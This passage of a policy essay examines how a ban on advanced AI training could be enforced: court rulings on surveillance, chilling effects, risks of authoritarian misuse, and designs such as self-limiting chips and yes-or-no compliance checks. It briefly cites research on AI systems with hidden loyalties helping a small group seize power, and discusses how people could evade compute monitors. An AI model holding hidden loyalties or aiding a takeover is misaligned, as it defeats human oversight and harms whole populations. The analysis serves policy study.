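*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allows a state, as an exception, to order general retention when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, a court or independent body must be able to review it, and retention must not become systematic. A government that believed in the danger of superintelligence could argue that it faced such a threat, but it would have difficulty meeting the other conditions, because enforcing a thirty-year ban would mean renewing a temporary order for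 thirty years.

The table relates the rulings to the monitoring a home-level ban might use. None of the rulings concerned AI, so the last column is a judgement about how they would apply.

| Monitoring | Nearest ruling | Probable position |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal scans of houses | U.S. Supreme Court, 2001 | Needs a warrant for each house |
| 15-minute meter readings used only to run the grid | Seventh Circuit, 2018 | Lawful without a warrant |
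| Police searches of everybody's meter readings | Seventh Circuit, 2018, and Sacramento County Superior Court, 2026 | Doubtful under the Constitution; may also break state law |
| Tracking researchers by phone | U.S. Supreme Court, 2026 | A search, even for two hours |
| Keeping everybody's internet connection records | EU Court of Justice, 2020 | Only for a limited time, during a serious threat |
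| Scanning internet traffic in bulk | European Court of Human Rights, 2021 | Possible with independent authorisation |
| Breaking encryption for all users | European Court of Human Rights, 2024 | Unlawful |
| A monitor inside every home computer | None close | Probably a search in the US |

Governments can amend statutes, and courts can change their minds after a disaster. But a ban has to work in every country at once, and countries differ in how much monitoring their courts permit. If home computers were enough for illicit training, a violator could train in the country with the strongest privacy law.

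### Code and research as speech

Restrictions on training runs regulate what people do with machines, but MIRI's draft would also require states to ban teaching or publishing certain research. In the US, this raises a free speech issue under the First Amendment.

Several American courts have treated computer code as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court sided with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without the export licence the government required. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

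That protection is weaker when a government objects to what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order barring a magazine from posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. Courts might uphold a ban on distributing ready-to-run training software for the same reason. A ban on a paper explaining a cheaper training method would be much harder to defend, because it would target the explanation itself. It is less clear whether a model's parameters, which no human can read, count as speech at all.

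The closest precedent for censoring dangerous science is a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, an American magazine that planned to publish an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article because of the possible consequences for nuclear war. Months later other people published similar information, and the government dropped the case. The order shows that an American court may ban publication when the feared harm is large enough, but the outcome suggests that such a ban achieves little once enough people can work out the secret themselves.

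Supporters of research restrictions could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government punish people who gave training or expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The law in that case covered only help given to organisations on a published list, and it did not restrict independent advocacy. A rule against teaching a training method to anyone would restrict far more speech.

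### Do people change their behaviour when watched?

Monitoring can also discourage people from doing legal things. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Because the news came suddenly, researchers could compare behaviour before and after it.

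The legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. After the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, views fell by about 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Comparison groups of articles on other subjects did not show the same drop. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the US and its main trading partners. Searches for terms that raters thought likely to get somebody into trouble with the US government also fell, but only by a few per cent.

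These studies measured behaviour but could not establish why people changed it. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and Penney's result depends partly on which articles he chose and how he modelled the trend. Sören Preibusch studied browsing and search records and found that interest in privacy tools rose after the revelations but soon faded.

PEN America, a writers' organisation, surveyed more than 500 American writers in late 2013, and 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. The respondents chose to answer a survey from a free-speech organisation, so they may not be typical of American writers. In an experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring the internet. Among those reminded, people who considered the monitoring justified became less willing to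 voice opinions they thought were unpopular.

The evidence makes some chilling effect likely but leaves its size and duration uncertain. The people studied had learned about secret surveillance that very rarely affected them personally. A home-level ban would be public, would concern a specific activity, and could lead to a visit from an officer, so its effect on that activity would probably be larger.

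A ban is meant to have some of that effect. The harm is that people would also give up legal work. A student whose small, legal training run has the same electricity use and chip readings as an illegal one may decide not to risk losing a computer for a month. Alignment researchers also use small models, and if monitoring discouraged them, it could delay the solution that is supposed to end the ban.

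### The dispute over proportionality

Hardly anyone argues that governments may never intrude on private life to prevent a disaster. Bostrom presumes that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would accept a large increase in it if that were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. People disagree about how probable a danger must be to justify the intrusion, and about who may be made to bear the burden of guarding against it.

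Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and they consider this unacceptable. Societies already take strict precautions, for instance in the nuclear industry, against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. If 10 per cent is roughly right, surveillance that substantially reduced the risk could be worth a great loss of privacy.

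Critics can object that the 10 per cent estimate is an opinion, not a measured frequency. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower figure. But a danger that nobody can rule out may still justify precautions when the harm would be irreversible.

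The nuclear comparison supports strict rules for AI companies better than it supports monitoring homes. Nuclear regulation burdens the people who choose to run a reactor and protects their neighbours without anyone inspecting the neighbours' houses, whereas a ban on AI training at home would subject the neighbours to inspection too.

The ban's duration makes this worse. In a 2000 ruling against drug checkpoints, the Supreme Court said that police could almost certainly set up a suitably limited roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. That roadblock would delay drivers for a few minutes, and the threat would soon pass. People under a home-level ban might spend most of their adult lives suspected of something they had never considered doing. Supporters can reply that the ban would end once alignment was solved, but nobody knows when that will be.

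The size of the danger is also a poor guide to the benefit of home monitoring, which can remove only the danger that comes from homes. Suppose 100 people attempt forbidden training, all of them would succeed without monitoring, and monitoring has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. The benefit then depends on how likely a single successful run is to cause a catastrophe.

| Chance that one successful run causes a catastrophe | Risk without monitoring | Risk with monitoring |
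|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |

Monitoring does the most good in the middle row. If every successful attempt is fatal, a system that stops 99 per cent of attempts will probably still fail, and the country will have given up its privacy for a somewhat better chance of survival. If success is almost always harmless, there is little risk to remove. Even in the middle row, the risk with monitoring would reach about 26 per cent over thirty years with 100 attempts a year.

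People who strongly believe in the danger do not necessarily support watching homes. Somebody who thinks that a single illicit superintelligence would kill everyone should doubt that intercepting 99 per cent of attempts is enough, and may prefer to spend the effort on keeping training expensive. MIRI's drafters, Scher and colleagues, hold roughly that view of the danger, yet they call monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable, even if it were feasible. Their position is consistent as long as their limits on research and chips prevent dangerous training on home computers. If those limits failed, they would have to accept either the monitoring or the risk.

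## How an enforcement system could serve authoritarian rule

Monitoring that can find a few hidden chips in a private house also tells a government a great deal about the people who live there. A government that wanted to silence its opponents could use it for that purpose, even if the people who built it cared only about AI. This could happen in at least five ways, which can overlap:

- Officials find new uses for data they already hold.
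- A later government takes over a system that an earlier one built in good faith.
- The enforcers exempt themselves from the ban and end up with the only advanced AI.
- Secrecy keeps courts, legislators and journalists from noticing abuse.
- A single world body enforces the ban, leaving no rival country to flee to or compare with.

### New uses for data already collected

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Singapore's TraceTogether app recorded which phones had been near each other. In June 2020 a minister promised that officials would use the data only to trace infections. Seven months later the government told parliament that the police could also obtain it for criminal investigations, because a general law already let them demand any data. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime.

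In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and they collect many Americans' messages in the process. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had wrongly searched such data more than 278,000 times in 2020 and early 2021. The people they looked up included protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI blamed confusion about the rules. Deliberate abuse seems rarer. In 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general listed 12 cases of intentional misuse in ten years, several by staff who had spied on their partners, but the list includes only cases that were discovered.

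Political leaders have also misused surveillance on purpose. In 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on Martin Luther King to look for communist influence, and the FBI used what it learned to try to discredit him. A Senate investigation reported in 1976 that FBI headquarters alone held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files.

Enforcing an AI ban in homes would produce a register of graphics-card owners, detailed electricity readings and a list of AI researchers and their employers. Tax inspectors and immigration officers could use much of this for other purposes, many of which would look reasonable individually.

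### What the police platform in Xinjiang looked for

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, already use some of the same signals to decide whom to investigate. Their system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, collects data about everybody in the region. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* is based on a Berlin security company's reverse engineering of the phone app that connects officers to the platform.

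The platform alerts officers when people use more electricity than it treats as normal, use a phone registered to somebody else, or leave their registered area without police permission. The app lists 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which hide what a person does online. It also prompts officers to look into people who avoid their front door or do not socialise with their neighbours.

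The Chinese authorities justify their surveillance platform in Xinjiang as a defence against terrorism, but Human Rights Watch found that many of the behaviours it flags, and perhaps most, have no clear connection to terrorism. The platform generates lists of people for officials to consider detaining. By estimates the organisation considers credible, the authorities were holding up to a million people in political education camps, without access to lawyers.

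The app shows what officers were told to look for, but not how often an electricity reading led to an arrest, because the researchers had no password and could not see live data. A police bulletin in the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *China Cables* (2019) gives some idea of the scale of detentions. In one week of June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps.

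Inspectors looking for hidden chips would also search for unusual electricity use and encrypted connections. They might only send a letter or visit the house, but a government could use their list of addresses to make arrests. Bostrom expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities with easily made bombs, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, though he does not recommend this. Two partly correlated tests for hidden training might also flag about a hundred innocent households for every guilty one, so a frightened government might not wait for better evidence.

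The surveillance platform in Xinjiang is evidence that a government can redirect such tools to almost any behaviour it dislikes. It is only weak evidence that surveillance makes governments authoritarian, because the Communist Party had ruled China for more than sixty years before building it.

### The Stasi's staff, and whether AI could replace them

Watching a whole population used to take a very large number of people. By 1988 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had more than 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the archive of its records. Some historians think the number of informers is too high, because the Stasi may have counted some people more than once and others never reported anything. East Germany had 16 million people, according to Deutsche Welle's *Citizen Spies* (2008), so the Stasi had one employee for every 176 people, or one for every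 57 if informers are included. At the same ratios, the United States would need about 1.9 million employees and 4 million informers.

The Stasi took decades to build its workforce. In the Frankfurt an der Oder region, the number of informers rose from 533 in 1952 to 4,977 in 1985. Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, calls informers the most important instrument of repression in East Germany. They reported on so many places and people that the surveillance covered nearly the whole country.

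AI could do much of the listening and reading. Suppose that each person in a country of 16 million speaks 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), and that a small model can read a million tokens for 10 US cents. Reading everything said in the country would cost about $34,000 a day, or $12 million a year. Microphones, transcription and storage would cost extra, but the cost of analysis would no longer limit how many people a government could watch.

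People would still have to collect the data and act on it. In Xinjiang, officials visited homes to ask about exercise equipment and relatives abroad, and the app sent officers to investigate the people it flagged. The platform gave officials more work and scored how well they did it. AI therefore seems likely to remove the limit on how much data a government can analyze well before it removes the limit on visits and arrests, although a government needs fewer arrests once people believe it sees everything.

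The number of people involved also matters because they can refuse to take part. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought point out that anyone seizing power has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. They worry about AI systems that could replace those people and stay loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable models. East Germany shows how much cooperation can matter. In December 1989 protesters occupied the Stasi's offices in Erfurt and six weeks later stormed its headquarters in Berlin. The Stasi's employees destroyed many of their files but could not keep the government in power.

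Data causes this kind of harm only when its holder has power over people. Nielsen remarks that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the average citizen, but Apple has no power of life and death over him. An agency enforcing a ban would have both the data and the power to search homes and prosecute people.

### Surviving every change of government

A government that builds an enforcement system can promise to use it only against illicit training, but it cannot bind its successors to that promise. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that officials switch on only with a warrant and use properly for many years. The cameras would be hard to remove, so they could still be there when a worse government took office.

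If each change of government in a country has a 2 per cent chance of bringing in rulers who would turn the system against their opponents, seven changes over thirty years give a 13 per cent chance that this happens at least once. With ten such countries, the chance that it happens in at least one is 76 per cent. The 2 per cent is a guess, but such changes are not unusual over thirty years. A thirty-year ban that began in 1965 would have lasted through military coups in Greece and Chile and nearly two years of emergency rule in India, all of which were democracies in 1965.

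The Dutch population register is the best-known example of capture. Dutch officials had built an unusually complete register for ordinary administration, and it recorded people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to help find Jews, and the officials who had designed it had no way to take it back. About three quarters of Dutch Jews died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter of the Jews in France. Historians also attribute this difference to other causes, such as the type of occupation government, so the difference does not measure the register's effect.

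The ban also has to be hard to cancel. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda by two of MIRI's treaty drafters, says the ban should last as long as necessary, which could be centuries. Barnett and Scher ask what would protect it from short-term political changes, and say it would need to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 after a new president took office. Measures such as treaty obligations and permanent agencies could stop a reckless government from leaving the ban, but they could also make it harder for a responsible one to dismantle monitoring that had gone wrong.

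The enforcement system would probably grow, since even officials with no political ambitions would have to keep asking for new powers as training became cheaper. Ćirković warns that surveillance could turn into totalitarianism through gradual steps like these, without anyone choosing it.

### Enforcers with the only advanced AI

The enforcers might exempt themselves from the ban to detect violations or defend against a rogue system. Bostrom discusses a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons, in which a world authority would order every state to disarm but might keep its own arsenal in case somebody cheated.

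The history of nuclear weapons suggests that such exemptions last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows only five states to have nuclear weapons and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. In 2025 those five still had more than 11,000 warheads between them. Exclusive access to advanced AI would be more useful to an authoritarian government, because AI could help with surveillance, propaganda and policing, while nuclear weapons are of little use for governing a country's own population.

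Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions for lifting MIRI's ban. An exempt project like this would be much safer than a secret one, but whoever controlled it would have the most capable AI in the world while everyone else was still under the ban. Barnett and Scher ask what controls would make such a project "properly democratic", and leave the question open.

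A government could also gain power over AI that already exists. MIRI's draft would let people keep using current models, but only small clusters could stay outside monitored facilities. Barnett and Scher say that centralising control of computing creates a major risk of authoritarian rule. As protections, they suggest mutual deterrence, arrangements that require several parties to act together, and AI systems trained to have shared values, but do not say how any of these would work. Without such protections, a government could cut off an opposition newspaper or a university by denying it computing time.

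### Secrecy

The enforcers would have good reasons to keep secrets. If they explained how they found hidden clusters, violators could learn to avoid detection, and if they published details of a cheaper training method, people could use it. But secrecy would also make abuse much harder to notice.

From 2006 a secret court repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Opponents could not contest the programme in public until 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents revealing it. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the people who sued could not show that the government had monitored them. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the collection of phone records.

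With AI, secrecy could also hide whether the monitoring was necessary. If a government announced that four gaming cards were now enough to train a dangerous model, independent scientists might have to break the law to check the claim. Bostrom acknowledges the argument that governments become dangerously unaccountable when they rely on secret information to justify harsh measures.

### A world body without rivals

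The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that earlier totalitarian regimes were unstable partly because freer countries existed. The regimes' citizens and leaders could see that people elsewhere were richer, and some could escape. The regimes also tended to soften when a dictator died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compare with, and better surveillance could make a change of leader less risky for the regime.

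Caplan guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He guessed 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. The difference between the last two figures shows how important he considered rivalry between states.

Bostrom similarly says that global governance could create a "single point of failure". If an extreme ideology or a special interest captured a world government, that government might never allow anybody to try an alternative. He adds that even without capture, it could be slow, unaccountable and remote from the people it governed. But his argument for stabilising a vulnerable world does not require a legitimate authority. He says that one superpower strong enough to impose the necessary measures on everyone else would,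 in theory, be enough.

MIRI's proposal is much less centralised than this. Its Executive Council would at first include only the United States and China, and states would enforce the rules at home. As long as the two remain rivals, each has a reason to expose the other's violations, which helps protect against a world dictatorship. Other countries would be less protected, because Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it stays flexible. The two powers could agree on rules that suited them both and impose them on other countries with sanctions.

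### Would unrestrained development concentrate power more?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse several parts of their plan, including centralised computing, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers, but argue that the alternative is far worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little to prevent them from taking power permanently. A ban would give societies time to set up institutions to prevent this. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts publication of nuclear research.

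This reply seems partly right, since a few hundred monitored data centres would give a government much less power than an obedient superintelligence would. But the 1 to 10 people would have that power only if the superintelligence did what they wanted, and the drafters think its developers are not on track to achieve that. They think a race would probably end in human extinction, which is a strong but separate argument for a ban. The warning about a small group taking power should most worry people who think alignment is fairly easy, and those people have the least reason to want a ban.

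The treaty's drafters were less emphatic six months before the draft, when Barnett and Scher rated four possible futures by their risk of "bad lock-in", such as a stable worldwide dictatorship. They gave a halt a medium rating, the same as light regulation of private companies, and gave a high rating only to a US government project to build superintelligence. These ratings are compatible with the treaty draft's position if light regulation would eventually lead to a government project, and Barnett and Scher do expect governments to take a larger role. But the ratings have only three levels and reflect their judgement, so they do not show that a halt carries far less authoritarian risk than the present course.

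The comparison also depends on whether the ban works. Suppose that without a ban there is a 20 per cent chance that a small group gains control of an obedient superintelligence, and a 25 per cent chance that such a group would use it to establish a lasting dictatorship. The risk of dictatorship from this source is then 5 per cent. If a ban halves that risk, it lowers the total risk of dictatorship only if the monitoring it requires adds less than 2.5 percentage points. If the ban fails because a state runs a secret project, that state could end up with both a superintelligence and a surveillance system covering its whole population.

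The risk the monitoring adds depends on how far it has spread. The table shows what a hostile government would gain as a ban extended to smaller clusters.

| What the ban monitors | What a hostile government would inherit | How well the drafters' reply holds |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | A list of sites and the power to close them | Well |
| Server rooms and AI researchers | Customer records, and the names and employers of perhaps 50,000 people | Fairly well, if the lists stay short |
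| Requests to AI models | A record of what millions of people ask | Poorly |
| Home computers | Monitoring equipment in millions of homes | The drafters do not defend this |

A ban on further development would also leave existing AI in use. Xinjiang's platform was already working in 2017, and today's models are much better at interpreting text and video. The ban might prevent an overwhelming concentration of power but do little about ordinary police states, which would keep the AI they already have and gain an internationally approved reason to monitor more people.

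### How similar safeguards have performed

Scher and colleagues suggest that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse. Expiry dates and independent audits are other common safeguards. Governments have tried versions of all these safeguards, with mixed results.

A narrow legal scope protects people only as long as governments respect the wording. The law behind the American phone records programme covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and the secret court accepted that nearly everybody's records could qualify. Legislators can also remove limits in an emergency. Congress suspended the legal confidentiality of census answers in 1942, and the Census Bureau then gave the Secret Service the names of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. With an AI ban, legislators would also have to keep widening the scope as training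 became cheaper.

Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a power, but they usually renew it. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, and versions of it remained in force until a permanent law replaced them in the early 2000s. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But the June 2015 expiry date of the phone records law helped to push Congress into ending bulk collection, and Congress let the law itself lapse in 2020. Under an AI ban, letting every power expire at once would be dangerous if the threat was real, so legislators would be under strong pressure to renew them all. With separate expiry dates, they could drop the monitoring of homes without ending the inspection of data centres.

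Of these safeguards, independent audit has the best record where auditors can see the system and officials have to respond. The FBI reduced its searches for Americans in Section 702 data from almost 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 in the year to November 2023, after criticism from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and changes to the FBI's rules. About 1.9 million of the earlier searches came from a single cyberattack investigation, so the fall exaggerates the improvement. The record of approval in advance looks weaker. The same court received nearly 34,000 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected 11, although its chief judge said in 2013 that it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of recent applications.

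A government that intends to abuse the system can also dismiss its auditors, so auditors who depend on the government offer little protection. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency, reported that it had found no case in which the phone records programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the board's members, which left it without enough members to start new investigations.

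Shared international control is meant to keep any single government from dismissing the auditors. International inspectors have helped detect weapons programmes, but strong states have also used them for their own ends. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

Requiring the United States and China to approve each other's access could limit that kind of abuse, but it would do much less to protect their own citizens. Inspectors would be looking for forbidden training, and each government would need the other to stay in the agreement, so neither would have much reason to object if the other used its chip register to find dissidents. Objections would be more likely if other countries had seats on the Executive Council and inspectors could report domestic misuse, but the ban depends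 on the cooperation of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to these changes.

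## Ways to enforce a ban with less intrusion

Audits and expiry dates restrict what officials do with information they already hold, but a government could also collect less. It could require home computers to block forbidden training without reporting it, collect only a yes-or-no compliance result from each machine, focus on the people most likely to break the ban, or prepare society to survive a violation. Nobody has used any of these methods to enforce a limit on AI training, though some of the components exist.

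### Computers that block forbidden training

Time-limited licences for data-centre chips would make owners keep asking for permission, whereas a self-limiting home computer would work without contacting anyone. It would run games and edit film as usual but stop any training run that exceeded the legal limit.

The nearest detailed design is for data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and everything outside, so it can check all data and instructions passing through against a set of rules. The design is mainly meant to let owners prove to others what their chips have done, but the same parts could enforce a rule silently. In a home computer, the processor would have to recognise training, add up the computation and halt the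 chip at the limit.

Code signing is a simpler and cruder method, in which the chip runs only programs that carry a digital signature from an approved body, as iPhones and most games consoles already do. The technology is mature, but somebody would have to approve every program, including the ones people write for themselves.

The guarantee processor remains a proposal. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares more secure versions with ones that manufacturers could introduce sooner. A simpler limit on consumer chips has already failed. In February 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that ran at about half speed when their software detected Ethereum mining, because miners were buying up the supply. A month later Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash was offering software that removed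 it from most of the cards. Nvidia's software had to detect only one well-known algorithm, whereas a limit on training would have to detect any training method, including ones not yet invented.

Supporters of a halt argue that it would give governments time to develop less intrusive enforcement. If governments know decades in advance that home computers will become dangerous, they can design private, secure hardware and let it replace the old machines. This depends on how quickly home computers become dangerous. By the earlier arithmetic, one H100 could do the work of sixteen after 29 years if training became 1.1 times more efficient each year, but after only 2.5 years at the historical rate of three. New chips usually take several years to design and manufacture, so the historical rate would leave almost no time to replace the old machines.

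Under Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the US and China jointly limit AI, governments would wait for a warning sign before redesigning consumer chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten post defending the plan, says that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could gather in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might limit sales of ordinary chips, switch to chips that cannot train AI, or both. At current growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s.

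Computer production is the wrong thing to monitor under a ban with a fixed danger level. If better methods cut the compute needed to reach that level 16-fold, the share of the world's devices needed would fall to between 0.3 and 0.6 per cent, even if nobody built another computer.

Even a perfect new chip would not restrict the machines people already own. If owners replaced a fifth of the remaining unrestricted machines each year, 30 million gaming computers would shrink to 3.2 million after ten years and about 350,000 after twenty. If one owner in 1,000 attempted illicit training each year, the authorities would still have to stop 99.997 per cent of attempts in the tenth year. The old machines would also become more dangerous as newer training methods needed less computation, and would-be violators would be the people most likely to keep them. A government could ban owning them, but enforcing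 that would bring back the home searches that the new chips were meant to avoid.

The other objection is that such chips would end general-purpose computing, the ability to run any program on a machine one owns. In a LessWrong debate, Nick Tarleton responded to a comparison with phones and consoles by noting that no law requires their restrictions and that people can easily buy unrestricted machines. He accepted that a rule limited to AI chips might not be very invasive if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted and only a few chipmakers had to comply. That exemption would be safe only for a limited time. If an ordinary processor were 100 times slower than an AI chip, more efficient training methods would make up the difference in about four years at the historical rate of improvement, or 48 years if efficiency improved by a factor of 1.1 each year.

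It is also unclear how to design a chip that cannot train AI. One reader of Astral Codex Ten points out that graphics and AI are both largely linear algebra (multiplying and adding big tables of numbers), so a chip that could not do it would be useless for games too. Another replies that a chip can be bad at AI without being incapable of it, and that taking away specialised chips would make training about ten times as expensive. At the historical rate of progress, that would delay the problem by a couple of years.

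Drawing a legal line between consumer and data-centre chips is hard for the same reason. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that chip designers could get around every proposed technical definition. It recommends that the US keep distinguishing chips by whether companies design or market them for data centres. For example, Nvidia responded to US export limits in 2022 by making a version of its A100 chip for China with slower connections that put it just below the threshold.

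If the factory fixes the chip's rules permanently, people will eventually find training methods that the rules don't cover. If officials can update the rules, they have a way into every computer and could block an encrypted messaging program as easily as a training program. So a computer that reports nothing could still give a government a great deal of power over its owner. Inspectors would also still have to watch the chip factories and look for smuggled or altered chips.

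### Checks that report only yes or no

An airport sniffer dog tells its handler whether a suitcase smells of explosives and nothing else about its contents. Structured transparency generalizes this idea to designing information flows that give recipients the answer they need and very little else. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) breaks the problem into five parts: keeping the input private, keeping the output from revealing too much, verifying the input, verifying the output, and controlling who can change the arrangement.

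American courts have been fairly lenient towards checks this narrow. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff of a car during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because it could reveal only contraband. But in 2013 it held that bringing a drug dog to the front door of a home was a search, so courts might not be as lenient about a yes-or-no check inside a home.

Suppose that the ban has grown to cover a small firm with sixteen H100s, which MIRI's draft would leave alone. A check on the firm might work like this:

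1. Sensors in each chip take the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training, such as power draw and memory use. A guarantee processor signs them so that the firm cannot substitute false ones.
2. A classifier on the same processor labels each half-minute as training or other work. The readings never leave the building.
3. The processor adds up the computation in the half-minutes labelled as training and compares it with the limit, which is 10^22 FLOP for unapproved training in MIRI's draft.
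4. Once a week it sends a signed message with one of two answers, "under" or "over".
5. If the answer is "over", or no message arrives, a person contacts the firm and asks for an explanation.
6. If the firm answers that it was only running a finished model, the inspector can ask it to disclose some of that work and repeat it. MIRI reports that Cankaya's method for reproducing a model's outputs exactly does not require the inspector to have identical hardware.
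7. If the explanation fails, the inspector applies for a warrant.

Almost all the firm's data stays private unless the check goes wrong, so the false alarm rate matters. At the error rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, a firm that ran its chips constantly and never trained anything would have 10^22 FLOP wrongly counted as training in about eight months, and every such firm would eventually get a visit.

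Resetting the total to zero each month would mostly solve this, because the mistakes would use up only about 13 per cent of the monthly allowance. A violator could exploit the reset by training a little each month, but at 10^22 FLOP a month it would take more than eight years to reach 10^24. The reset becomes less safe as training methods improve, because the amount of compute that is dangerous falls while the allowance stays the same.

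Inspectors would also have to follow up with server rooms that failed to report, because otherwise a violator could escape detection by unplugging the network. If 1 per cent of 37,600 server rooms failed to report in a given week because of a power cut or a broken cable, inspectors would have 376 to contact.

The check reduces how much the parties have to trust each other, but somebody still has to trust the following:

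- The hardware. A hidden flaw could let the manufacturer or its government falsify the answers. Publishing the design helps only if people can also confirm that the finished chips match it.
- The classifier. The firm would want to inspect it to be sure that it looked for nothing except training. But publishing it would help violators design disguises, and keeping it secret would mean asking firms to trust the authorities.
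- The list of machines. A firm's honest answer about sixteen chips says nothing about a seventeenth in the basement.
- The people who can change the question. The same equipment could look for other kinds of work after a software update.

The last of these is the main subject of the dispute over Plan A's privacy promises. Plan A would give governments physical access to most AI inference through taps on optical cables, and promise some consumers "zero data retention", meaning that AI companies would not store their requests. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that officials could easily drop the promise and keep the taps. Full protection would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run with no protection. The critique says the plan has elaborate measures to stop countries leaving the agreement but none to make them keep the privacy rules, and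 calls its approach to privacy "a hope, which is not a plan". One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and that governments could abandon the safeguards in rival proposals too. That seems true, but it does not justify taps that carry readable data. A guarantee processor that never sends the data out would be harder to abuse, because officials would have to change the equipment first.

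This design's classifier works on small machines, but no chip on sale has the tamper-proof processor that would make the classifier's readings trustworthy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* describes such tools as incomplete solutions that make more selective sharing possible.

Scher considers automated checks like these the best option for declared companies, with people stepping in only when the software finds something. A home version would need the same hardware as a self-limiting computer, plus a permanent connection to the authorities. It would report violations that a self-limiting computer would only block, so its main advantage would be checking whether the blocking worked.

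### Watching the likeliest violators

A government could closely examine a few people, firms and purchases and leave nearly everybody else alone. It might choose the people and firms by Scher's definition of high-risk researchers and organisations, which covers those whose legal work resembles the forbidden work or who have the expertise and money to do it.

Astral Codex Ten compares rules like these to the control of addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and keep records, but hardly anyone else notices, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Chip controls might be simpler because there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them. The post also notes that in January 2026 the US introduced bank-style identity checks for buyers of certain chips, as part of a policy on sales to China, with little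 public protest.

This comparison works for the part of drug control that regulates companies. Enforcement against illegal drugs has involved searches, informers and raids on homes, and Astral Codex Ten cites the same history as an example of bans that can expand government power. A ban on AI training would resemble pharmacy regulation as long as violators needed equipment that only companies bought, but it would look more like the rest of drug policy once home computers were enough.

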